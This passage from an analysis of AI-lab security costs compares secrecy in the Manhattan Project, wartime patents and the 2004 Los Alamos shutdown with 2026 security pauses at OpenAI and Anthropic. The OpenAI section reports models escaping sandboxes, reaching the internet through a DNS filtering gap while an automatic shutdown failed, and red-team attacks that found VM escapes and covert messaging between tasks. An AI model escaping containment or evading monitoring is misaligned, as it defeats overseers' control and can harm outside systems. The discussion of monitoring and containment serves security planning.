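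A useful benchmark would give comparable researchers the same tasks on an open network and a sealed one, and record where the time goes. It would need to run for months, because in the first weeks people would lose time to an unfamiliar system with many of its tools missing, and a short test would count that as a permanent slowdown. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, advice for a lab's chief information security officer, recommends trying a simple version of a new control, letting users complain about the friction and then improving it, while engineers can still fall back on their old way of working. If the lab waits until security is critical, engineers have to use whatever the security team can put together quickly, which would hurt productivity much more.

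### When AI runs the experiments

Human approvals will reduce research output by a larger share as AI speeds up the rest of the work. If an approval takes time d and the rest of the cycle takes time T, the share of output lost is d / (T + d), the same formula as for the fixed delays in confidential computing. A one-day approval lengthens a ten-day cycle to 11 days and cuts output by 9%. If AI agents shorten the rest of the cycle to one day, the same approval lengthens the cycle to two days and halves output.

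| Rest of the cycle | Loss with a one-day approval | With a one-hour approval | With a five-minute approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days | 9% | 0.4% | 0.03% |
| One day | 50% | 4% | 0.3% |
| One hour | 96% | 50% | 8% |

These figures assume that work runs around the clock and that each experiment has to wait for the result of the one before. In that case, a one-day approval also limits how much automation can speed up research. A cycle that takes 11 days without automation, including the approval, will still take at least one day however quickly the agents work, so research can become at most 11 times as fast.

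AI agents can avoid some of this waiting by running many experiments in parallel, but then the number of reviewers becomes the limit. Suppose 800 agents each submitted new code for an enclave twice a day, and a person needed 15 minutes to review each submission. That would take 400 hours of review a day, or 50 people on eight-hour shifts. Their salaries would be a small expense for a frontier lab, but the lab would have to find and vet them all, and people who read AI-written code all day will miss things. AI could do much of the reviewing, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may plant inputs designed to fool AI reviewers.

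To avoid this bottleneck, the draft makes an exception that lets AI agents run experiments on confined machines outside the enclaves without full human review. An agent could test hundreds of ideas on less sensitive models without waiting for anyone, and submit code for the enclave only when an idea looked good enough to try on the strongest model.

This could remove most of the delay, depending on how often an experiment needs the enclave. If each experiment takes a day and one in ten also needs a one-day approval, ten experiments in a row take 11 days instead of ten, a 9% loss of speed. If each experiment takes an hour, the same ten take 34 hours instead of ten, a 71% loss. To keep the loss to 10% with hour-long experiments, the lab would have to make the approval much faster or send only about one experiment in 200 through it.

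The exception also makes security depend more on the confined machines, which have to contain whatever a mistaken, sabotaged or misaligned model writes when people haven't fully reviewed its code. The first version of the draft leaves defenses aimed specifically at misaligned models for later revisions. If those revisions add more human checks, some of the delay will come back.

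## What did secrecy cost earlier research programs?

Three earlier American cases left good enough records to check how much secrecy slowed the work. During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs under strict rules about who could know what, and the US patent office ordered thousands of inventors to keep their inventions secret. In 2004, Los Alamos National Laboratory stopped most of its work after a laser accident and the apparent loss of two classified computer disks. Secrecy or security had drawbacks in each case, but only the patent records allow a comparison with similar work that stayed open.

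### Need-to-know in the Manhattan Project

The US Army took over the atomic program in 1942, and General Leslie Groves soon became its head. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a government history by the National Counterintelligence Center, says the program's leaders wanted secrecy to hide the work from Germany and Japan, avoid spurring Germany to speed up its own program, prevent sabotage and take the enemy by surprise. The Army therefore divided the staff into small teams that could not discuss each other's work. Plant managers also split their orders for raw materials so that suppliers would not know what the plants were making.

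In June 1943, Groves and the heads of the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories agreed on what the two sites could tell each other. They named the people who could take part and limited the exchange to information that would benefit both sites. Production reactors, weapons and schedules were off limits. The most sensitive matters could be discussed only when J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, or a designated group leader visited Chicago. Within weeks, Oppenheimer was worried that the links between the laboratories were inadequate.

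Groves relaxed security when it threatened to delay the bomb, and later wrote that "speed of accomplishment was paramount". In July 1943, he ordered a clearance for Oppenheimer, who had past ties to Communists, because he considered him "absolutely essential to the project". An AI lab that vets its own staff could make similar exceptions, with similar risks.

### Did compartmentalization delay the bomb?

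In December 1945, the physicist Leo Szilard told a Senate committee that compartmentalization had delayed the atomic bomb by 18 months, as Leviero reported in *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*. Szilard said that without compartmentalization, the United States would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe.

Szilard's memo *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (1944) describes how the delay came about. At Columbia University, Szilard and Enrico Fermi were studying nuclear fission while Harold Urey was working on separating the light form of uranium. From the fall of 1940, secrecy rules kept the two groups from exchanging views freely. Szilard and Fermi had made the necessary measurements, but they didn't realize that separated uranium could make a lightweight bomb. British physicists, who were free to discuss both subjects, worked it out and told the US government in mid-1941.

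This is a believable account of how secrecy can hide an important idea, but it doesn't support the full 18 months. Fall 1940 to mid-1941 is less than a year. The rest would have to come from later effects, which are harder to check. Szilard thought that scientists would probably have found faster and cheaper ways to separate uranium if more of them had known the basic facts, but he admitted that nobody could say which methods they had missed.

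The memo also attributes several delays to causes other than secrecy. Until December 1941, the work had too little money. In 1942, the Chicago laboratory had no authority to buy its own materials, which "nearly wrecked" the project. The Army's choice of an unsuitable engineering firm delayed the work by another four months. Szilard's technical forecasts weren't always right. He gave the production reactors under construction little more than an even chance of running for a reasonable time, but they went on to make the plutonium for the first bomb test.

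A delay in the science also matters less when the project is waiting for something else. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, writes that Groves considered the scientists' contribution crucial, but only one of many critical parts of the project. Once it was clear how to build a bomb, the project also needed enormous factories, and a physicist who solved a problem a month sooner might still have had to wait for uranium or plutonium. Similarly, slower research delays an AI lab less while it is waiting for its next data center than when it has plenty of chips and needs a better idea.

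Secrecy also drove people away. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, saying the secrecy policy meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". He thought he would be more useful to the war effort at Westinghouse, his previous employer. An AI researcher who quits over similar rules might join a direct competitor.

### The open laboratory and its spies

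Los Alamos was less compartmentalized inside its fence. Oppenheimer insisted on weekly scientific meetings because he thought the hardest problems required open discussion. According to the Nuclear Museum, only the top scientists there had this freedom, and the rule for everyone else was "Stick to your knitting!"

Openness may have sped up routine work too. The Army had sent skilled young recruits to Los Alamos to run calculations on punched-card machines, without telling them what the numbers meant. The physicist Richard Feynman got permission to explain the purpose, and recalled that the recruits then began to invent better methods. Los Alamos National Laboratory says that Feynman and his colleagues cut the time for each simulation of the plutonium bomb's implosion from three months to less than three weeks. One of their methods was to run two or three problems through the machines at once,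 which they might have discovered anyway. The episode is therefore weak evidence for any particular speedup, but it suggests that people improve a process more easily when they know what it is for.

The most useful secrets the Soviet Union obtained during the war also came from Los Alamos, according to the National Counterintelligence Center. Soviet sources there included Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, and David Greenglass, an Army sergeant. American agents didn't learn of this spying until late summer 1945, after the war had ended.

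Soviet agents got technical information from Berkeley and Chicago as well as from the laboratory, so the laboratory's openness doesn't fully explain the leaks. Because Fuchs worked on the bomb itself, he would have known a great deal even under strict rules. Compartmentalization limits how much one insider can take, but it can't keep a secret from someone who needs it to do their job. Investigators found no German or Japanese spying on the project, which could mean that secrecy worked against those countries or that they never made a serious attempt.

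### Patents under secrecy orders

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) used much more evidence. From July 1940, the US patent office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret, and it suspended the patent for as long as the order lasted. Applicants had no right of appeal and, from 1941, risked up to two years in prison if they disclosed the invention. The office issued at least 11,182 of these orders during the war, covering about one in 25 applications. In November 1945, the government canceled almost all of them at once.

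A direct comparison of secret and open patents would be misleading, because reviewers chose the more important inventions to keep secret. Secret patents eventually received about 2.6 more citations than other patents of the same type and year, against an average of 4.6, which could make secrecy look helpful.

The mass cancellation offers a way around this problem. An invention from 1940 could spend five years under an order, while one from 1945 spent only a few months. Gross therefore compared two gaps:

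effect of longer secrecy = (secret − open, filed in 1940) − (secret − open, filed in 1945)

Each gap is between patents in the same technical class and filing year. If reviewers were equally selective throughout the war, their preference for important inventions cancels out and the effect of the longer secrecy remains. Gross found little sign that the reviewers' standards had changed. He also ran the same test on patents that reviewers had considered for secrecy but left open, and found no such effect.

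For applications filed in 1940 and 1941, secrecy added about two and a half years to the wait for a patent, roughly doubling it. Its effect on later inventions depended on who owned the patent. Across all patents, Gross found no significant difference in whether they were ever cited. But among owners that did no research for the government's wartime science office, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those from 1940, relative to comparable open patents. Citations are a reasonable measure of follow-on work here because most of them in these data mean that a patent examiner judged a later invention to be closely related.

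The loss appeared in patents filed three or four years after the original one and then faded, which Gross interprets as a missing generation of follow-on inventions. It was mainly in whether a patent received one or two citations, not in higher counts, so the study provides little evidence that secrecy held back the most influential inventions.

Firms with a large share of their patent applications under secrecy orders were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without a government research contract. These firms may have invented less in those fields, or kept inventing without applying for patents.

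To study sales, Gross searched the product catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from patents that reviewers had never considered for secrecy appeared in a catalog. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 the difference was no longer significant. This pattern is consistent with a temporary ban on sales, though the evidence covers only one company.

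The orders seem to have kept inventions out of public view. Gross tracked words that first appeared in wartime patent titles and found that the words from secret patents didn't become much more common in other patents and in books until 1945. But spies don't publish what they steal, so the test can't show whether the orders stopped espionage. Other wartime censorship may also have helped keep the words out of print.

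### What the patent study means for AI labs

Besides keeping information secret, the wartime orders took away patent protection and often prevented sales, so a firm could lose any reason to keep developing an invention. An AI lab with defense-grade security can still use its algorithmic insights in its own models and earn money from them, which should make its losses smaller. Frontier labs also already keep many of their best methods private, so tighter security would take less away from outside researchers than the wartime orders did.

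The wartime contractors are the closest match for a lab that works with the government. They showed no measurable loss of follow-on inventions, perhaps because they could ask for permission to share secret work with military suppliers. But they also had a guaranteed customer, and Gross can't separate the two explanations. The study doesn't cover barriers between teams inside one company, which would cause much of the friction under the draft SL5 standard.

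Delays matter more in AI. RAND cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power a model needs about every eight months. At that rate, a delay of two and a half years covers almost four halvings, or a 13-fold improvement. A method released after such a delay might already be obsolete, in which case outsiders would never get most of its value.

### The 2004 shutdown at Los Alamos

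In July 2004, staff at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, reported two classified computer disks missing. A week later, a laser partly blinded a student who wasn't wearing the required eye protection. In both cases, employees had ignored procedures and tried to cover up the incident. On July 16, the director halted all but critical work. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), an investigation by Congress's audit office, found that senior managers were also reacting to a longer decline in safety and security.

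The two disks had never existed. Someone had entered inventory numbers for them, and employees later falsified the records to hide the mistake.

The laboratory sorted its work into 384 activities and restarted the least dangerous ones first:

| Type of work | Activities | When almost all of them resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, such as administration and unclassified computing | 341 | By mid-August 2004 |
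| Moderate risk, such as light laboratory work | 25 | Late August to November 2004 |
| High risk, such as work with nuclear materials or classified disks | 18 | October 2004 to February 2005 |

Some explosive tests continued throughout under special oversight and didn't return to normal rules until May 2005.

Los Alamos estimated that its shutdown cost $121 million, while the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the laboratory, estimated $370 million. They used different methods. If a unit spent $10,000 a day on staff and a tenth of its work was still on hold, the laboratory would count $1,000 a day, while NNSA would count the full $10,000 until everything had restarted. NNSA's chief called an earlier version of the agency's figure "an upper limit", according to Government Executive's *Los Alamos laboratory shutdown cost up to $367 million* (2005).

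GAO did not accept either estimate as an accurate total, because the laboratory hadn't recorded how much time staff spent on the shutdown. It calculated that including all support costs would have raised the laboratory's figure to about $155 million. The spending affected by the shutdown therefore probably lies between $155 million and $370 million, but neither number measures lost research. Some scientists used the time to write papers or catch up on other projects, but both totals leave out the cost of fixing 3,047 less urgent problems after work resumed.

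The stoppage also affected other sites. Sandia National Laboratories couldn't make 300 weapon components, worth $75,000 each, because Los Alamos had stopped supplying a part. Even so, managers told GAO that almost all programs had recovered by the end of September 2005, and the main nuclear weapons programs had moved only one major delivery date. They caught up by exempting urgent work from the stoppage, changing the order of tests, dropping some less important tests and leaving less time to analyze results. These managers had an interest in reporting a recovery, which they achieved partly by accepting more risk.

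Security was only one cause of the shutdown, and nobody can say how much of the cost it accounts for. The cost of a related order is easier to isolate. On July 23, the Department of Energy told all its sites to stop classified work with removable disks and drives until they had counted the devices. Almost all resumed within six weeks, and the sites other than Los Alamos reported costs of $13.2 million. Most of that total was estimated, and GAO couldn't verify the estimates, but it suggests that a narrow stoppage can be far cheaper than closing a whole laboratory.

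The shutdown didn't solve the security problem. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) reports that a contract worker unlawfully took classified information out of the lab in 2006.

### Steady drag and sudden stoppage

The Manhattan Project's rules slowed work a little every day, whereas the 2004 shutdown stopped a great deal of it at once. A common unit makes the two easier to compare:

- Steady drag costs the share of output lost multiplied by the time the rules are in force.
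- A stoppage costs the share of work halted multiplied by the length of the halt.

Los Alamos had a budget of about $2 billion a year, so the shutdown's estimated cost of $155 million to $370 million is equivalent to closing the whole laboratory for four to ten weeks. If strict security cut an AI lab's research output by a fifth, the lab would lose slightly more than ten weeks of output every year. By this rough measure, the yearly loss would exceed even the highest estimate for the Los Alamos shutdown, one of the best-known security shutdowns in American science, though people might get used to a steady loss.

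A small slowdown can still be worth accepting to avoid a stoppage. A rule that slows all work by 2% uses up about one week a year. It would make up for that lost time if it prevented one shutdown on the scale of the one at Los Alamos every four to nine years, even without counting the value of stopping a theft.

A lab can recover from a stoppage more easily if its schedule has slack, as the recovery at Los Alamos suggests. A constant slowdown uses up that slack. But a stoppage can come at the worst time, and it lasts longest for the most sensitive work, which in an AI lab would probably be research on the strongest model. The AI lab would also have to pay for idle chips and might lose sales, whereas the government kept funding Los Alamos throughout its stoppage.

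An AI lab could also find it harder to decide when to restart. Los Alamos could count its disks, but an inventory would not reveal stolen model weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original file in place. The AI lab would have to search its records for signs of a copy.

Strict rules can cause stoppages as well as prevent them. The missing disks were a bookkeeping error, and a lab that tracks every drive, visitor and signature will make errors of that kind too. A stoppage can also lead to new procedures that slow later work. Los Alamos moved its remaining 20,000 classified disks and drives into 20 guarded libraries, where specialists had to count them every day. By February 2005, NNSA had agreed to weekly counts.

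## What have AI labs' own security delays shown?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some of their most advanced work, partly to improve security. These delays are more relevant here than the cases of missing disks or wartime patents, because they happened at frontier labs under commercial pressure. But the companies were also trying to control how their own models behave, and they have published very few figures.

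### OpenAI's summer stoppages

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox, a closed test environment, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI responded much as Los Alamos had in 2004, by stopping a broad class of work and restarting it piece by piece. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever a job could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a limited, more secure way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each remaining workload before it resumed.

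OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to harden its research environments, test them with attacks and extend its monitoring. When the company announced the pause on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. A significant number of workloads involving Astra, an upcoming model that OpenAI thought might have a critical level of hacking ability, were also on hold.

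OpenAI gave safety and alignment research (alignment means making a model behave as intended) first access to the new environments. This shows that a lab can offset some of the extra burden on safety research by giving that research priority.

OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company had a reason to stress its sacrifices after an embarrassing break-in, and it gave no total for them. It estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored, though this varied a lot between workloads. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

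If monitored inference took up half of a one-gigawatt site, for example, a 20% monitoring overhead would require another 10% of the site's capacity, worth about $850 million a year at Epoch AI's prices. This suggests that monitoring could use more computing power than well-tuned confidential computing, which has an overhead of about 3% in inference. OpenAI's system mainly monitors for models that misbehave on their own, but it could also catch an outsider who had hijacked a model, so a lab at SL5 would probably want something similar. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost of monitoring directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

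### The September escape and the internet ban

The new controls failed within weeks. On September 20, a research model working on a search task had access only to a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used the gap to reach a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

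OpenAI then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. Many projects probably lost less than those 11 days, because the company at first stopped only the affected run. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the wider halt came on September 25.

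OpenAI also lost at least some of the computing power it had already used to train the model that escaped, because it decided not to resume that run and planned a new one instead. The length of the pause doesn't include this loss. If the abandoned run had used a tenth of a one-gigawatt site for 30 days, its computing power would have cost about $70 million.

The August and September pauses lasted at most 25 days in total. If they halted half of the company's research, the company lost the equivalent of 12 or 13 days of full output, or about 3% of a year. That is far less than the ten weeks it would lose in a year to a steady 20% slowdown. The comparison somewhat understates the effect of the pauses, because some workloads stayed offline for longer and the new controls may have slowed the work that resumed.

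On October 23, OpenAI said it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The company had its strongest models attack the new offline environments. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the attacks revealed ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and pass messages between tasks that should have been isolated. By November, a central system could cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

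The ban is evidence that a lab can train frontier models without a live internet connection. But it is much narrower than the air gap in the draft SL5 standard, because OpenAI's researchers can still use the internet for their own work.

Some of OpenAI's other changes could slightly slow every future run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company also expects to "hit pause" again as new problems appear.

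### Anthropic's planned delay

Anthropic, by contrast, planned its delay without an incident prompting it. On November 30, its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data.

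Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). It wanted the extra weeks mainly to better protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

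Much of Anthropic's work continued during the delay. The delay applies to pretraining, not to all research and development, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out, and customers kept their access to current Claude models. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose such a pretense. Neither had evidence, but a delay that falls in a natural gap between two runs would lose far less time and money than one that leaves a finished plan and a reserved block of chips waiting.

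The six weeks also don't show how much time the security work required. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, Amodei had already argued that labs should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. Going slower was therefore partly the purpose of Anthropic's delay.

The staff transfers may set research back more than the delay does. Nolan reports that in recent months Anthropic had indefinitely moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. The company was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. A hundred people do 600 person-weeks of work in six weeks and 5,200 in a year. The loss is whatever they would have contributed to the next models. It is unclear how much of that loss to attribute to security, since protecting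 weights is only one of the four kinds of work they moved to.

There is little sign so far that the delay drove anyone away. Nolan describes safety researchers who left or criticized Anthropic, but they did so because they thought it was moving too fast. A six-week delay changes daily working conditions much less than compartmentalization would.

### What investors made of it

Anthropic went public on November 19 and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Eleven days later, with the company holding back its next product, its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters figure of about 8% in early trading, to $98.85.

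The reaction suggests at most that investors did not treat a six-week delay, at a company with a great deal of new cash, as a serious loss. It does not show that investors like delays. The share price had dipped below $83 the week before and must have recovered to about $91.50 before the announcement, so it had already moved by 10% or more for other reasons. Rumors that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and the proposals in Amodei's essay for regulating the whole industry, could also have affected the price.

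### How six weeks could become two or three days

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" for a race in which US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, though rivals may not gain from it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports a much smaller effect on progress. The model used by Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project (which produced the AI 2027 scenario), projects that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

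The two statements are compatible because Amodei is describing the schedule of one model, while Lifland is forecasting when AI will reach a later milestone. A lab can make up most of the lost time before that milestone because its research continues.

A delayed run can make up some of the lost time because algorithms improve while it waits. If they halve the computing power a model needs every eight months, as an estimate cited by RAND suggests, six weeks of research reduce it by about 11%, and a 100-day run could finish 11 days sooner. Researchers can also keep improving the models they already have. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses a plan by OpenAI's chief scientist for limits based on how well pretrained models predict text. The chief scientist concedes that such limits miss any advance made outside pretraining,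 and a pretraining delay has the same gap.

What remains is the help that the new model would have given to research during the weeks it didn't yet exist. A simple formula gives a rough idea of its size:

days lost = length of delay × (1 − research speed with the old model ÷ research speed with the new one)

| Research speed with the new model | Progress lost in a six-week delay |
|---|---|
| 5% faster | 2 days |
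| 8% faster | 3 days |
| 25% faster | 8 days |
| Twice as fast | 21 days |

The AI Futures Project's model is far more elaborate, so this calculation only illustrates the logic. Under these simple assumptions, a loss of two to three days corresponds to a new model that speeds up research by 5% to 8%. The delay would be longer if the new model transformed research. The estimate would also be much too low if the postponed model were itself the first with dangerous capabilities, because those capabilities would arrive almost six weeks late, minus whatever time the lab saved through a better training method.

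Delays that recur with every model have a much larger effect in the same kind of forecast. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate as a safety measure, but it has a larger effect in the forecasts than the six-week delay. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such rules would postpone superintelligence.

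| Measure | Milestone | Projected delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
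| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The total delay can exceed the wait itself because each late model also delays the next one it helps to build. All five figures are forecasts from one group's modeling, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation, and the milestones differ. Hardening would resemble the 14-day rule more than the single delay if a lab needed two weeks to move each new model into a weight enclave, sign the programs that use it and approve the people who work with it. The lab could then lose weeks of progress, compared with days for a longer one-time interruption.

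None of these forecasts estimates financial costs. A product that reaches the market six weeks late loses six weeks of sales even if the lab's research barely slows down.

### Containing a model is only part of SL5

The 2026 delays tested some of what SL5 requires. OpenAI had to isolate workloads, watch them constantly and be able to shut them off, all of which would also help against state attackers. But containing a model doesn't require a lab to vet its researchers to the highest level, put them in shielded rooms, ban video calls or limit which colleagues they can talk to. Those measures are the most likely to slow people down, and the delays provide almost no evidence about them.

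Six weeks is also far too short for new buildings or chips, so Anthropic can use the time only for things like access rules, software, monitoring and network changes. OpenAI's pauses were even shorter and followed emergencies, so they are a better guide to what it takes to repair weak defenses in a hurry than to what it takes to work under strong ones for years.

Anthropic introduced stricter protections in 2025 under ASL-3, the third level of its safety scale, but public figures for how much money or research time they took are hard to find. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, but that statement is too general to support a cost estimate. A count of experiments completed before and after a security upgrade would be more useful than any of the announcements, but only the labs could provide it.

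## Does a lab that hardens alone lose ground to domestic rivals?

A single six-week delay gives a lab's rivals little time to pull ahead, but hardening can slow research for years. US labs compete for the same customers, researchers and chips, so a lab that hardens alone could fall further behind every year. Nevo writes that heavy unilateral spending on security "creates competitive disadvantages if other market leaders don't follow suit".

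### Why hardening alone could be a handicap

Money is probably the smallest part of the handicap for the largest labs. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand shortly before it went public, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's prospectus. In the middle case, hardening a one-gigawatt site would add $1.3 billion in construction costs, about 1% of that amount.

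Lost speed matters more. If hardening cuts research output by 20%, a lab takes 12 months to do what an otherwise equal rival does in 9.6, so it falls 2.4 months further behind every year. Amodei says US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a leading lab could fall behind its rivals after two years at this rate.

The gap could also widen over time, because a lab that releases its models later earns less, buys fewer chips and runs fewer experiments. A late model also delays the next one. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless its AI can take over much of the work of improving AI. A lab that believes this has a strong reason to avoid anything that slows its research.

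Researchers may also leave for a rival that offers similar pay without escorts, travel notices or limits on which colleagues they may talk to. The evidence that such restrictions drive people away is mostly anecdotal, such as Edward Condon's departure from Los Alamos. A lab could offer higher pay to compensate. If 1,000 researchers earn $1 million each, a 20% raise would cost $200 million a year, which a large lab can afford. But a raise may not keep someone who wants to publish or discuss ideas freely, and losing a few such people can matter a great deal.

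It is unclear how quickly a slower lab would lose customers. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic went through a rough patch in the third quarter of 2026, when its models compared less well with those of OpenAI and others. Its revenue still grew by 45% in three months, to $16.8 billion, though Mowshowitz considers that disappointing for Anthropic. Nobody has reported that hardening contributed to the rough patch, but the episode suggests that a lab can lag for a few months without losing its business, though a lag that grew every year would be more dangerous.

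### What the hardened lab gets in return

Hardening keeps more of a lab's secrets from domestic rivals as well as from spies, and the lab can still learn from what those rivals publish and sell. Suppose rivals normally pick up a quarter of the lab's progress through leaks and departing staff, and hardening halves that share. A rival would then miss an eighth of the lab's 9.6 months of yearly progress, or 1.2 months. That would offset half of the 2.4-month lag, or less if the rival finds some of the same methods independently.

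This benefit depends heavily on compartmentalization, because much of what domestic rivals learn probably comes from people who change jobs. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor. A researcher who knows only one part of a project has less to take to the next employer, but compartmentalization also slows research.

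Government contracts are a more direct reward. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), examines how US industries enforce security standards. Contractors that handle classified information must follow the rules of the National Industrial Security Program, and cloud providers need authorization from a program called FedRAMP before federal agencies are supposed to use them. However, these programs reward a lab for meeting a standard, not for exceeding it, and neither requires SL5. Agencies also don't always enforce the FedRAMP requirement. According to the report, some used unauthorized cloud services because approvals took too long.

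Good security also doesn't guarantee a government's business. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026, effectively blacklisting it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cited the company's refusal to remove safeguards from its model, according to Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. The dispute was over how the military could use the model, not how well Anthropic protected it, but the company still lost access to an obvious customer for a highly secure lab.

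Private customers also care about security, but mostly about the safety of their own data. A bank may want proof that a lab won't leak its documents, and confidential computing can help provide it. The bank has much less reason to pay extra for a lab that keeps its researchers in shielded rooms. Some security measures, such as keeping records of customers' prompts to look for attacks, could even put customers off. Mowshowitz mentions "data retention issues" with Anthropic's Fable model in explaining the weak quarter.

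Preventing breaches alone seems unlikely to make up for what a lab loses by hardening. OpenAI lost perhaps 3% of a year's output to its August and September pauses, so hardening would have to prevent roughly six such episodes a year to offset a steady 20% slowdown. A theft could do far more damage than a pause, but much of the harm would fall on other people. Nevo gives the example of a foreign adversary that plants a backdoor in an AI system for use in wartime. The backdoor wouldn't reduce the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little financial reason to spend enough on preventing the attack.

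A hardened lab would also be ready if strict rules arrived. Suppose a lab sees a 25% chance of such rules and thinks early hardening would save it six months of delay. The expected gain is 1.5 months, less than the lab loses in one year at a 20% slowdown. Being ready is a much stronger reason for preparation that doesn't slow research, such as reserving a suitable site, than for working under full restrictions years before anyone requires them.

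### A two-lab example

Whether a lab should harden depends partly on what its rival does. Suppose two equal labs, A and B, each decide whether to harden or stay lax. Each percentage point of slowdown costs a hardened lab $100 million a year because its products improve more slowly. If its rival is lax, another $200 million in business moves to the rival.

The benefits of hardening alone are worth $1.5 billion a year after direct expenses such as buildings and guards. If both labs harden, the benefits rise to $4.5 billion for each, because a thief shut out of one lab can no longer steal similar methods from the other. The table shows each lab's yearly gain or loss, in billions of dollars, compared with both staying lax. All the inputs are illustrative.

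| Choices | 10% slowdown: A | 10% slowdown: B | 20% slowdown: A | 20% slowdown: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay lax | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A hardens | −1.5 | +2.0 | −4.5 | +4.0 |
| Only B hardens | +2.0 | −1.5 | +4.0 | −4.5 |
| Both harden | +3.5 | +3.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 |

With a 20% slowdown, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. If B hardens, A earns $4 billion by staying lax and $2.5 billion by hardening. If B stays lax, A loses $4.5 billion by hardening and nothing by staying lax. The same is true for B, so each lab is better off staying lax whatever the other does. Both therefore stay lax and gain nothing, although each would have gained $2.5 billion if both had hardened.

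With a 10% slowdown, the labs have a coordination problem instead. A still loses by hardening alone, but if B hardens, A earns more by hardening too ($3.5 billion) than by not hardening ($2 billion). Each lab will harden if it is confident enough that the other will.

The switch between the two happens where a lab gains equally from hardening and from staying lax next to a hardened rival:

slowdown at the switch = yearly benefit when both harden ÷ yearly loss per percentage point

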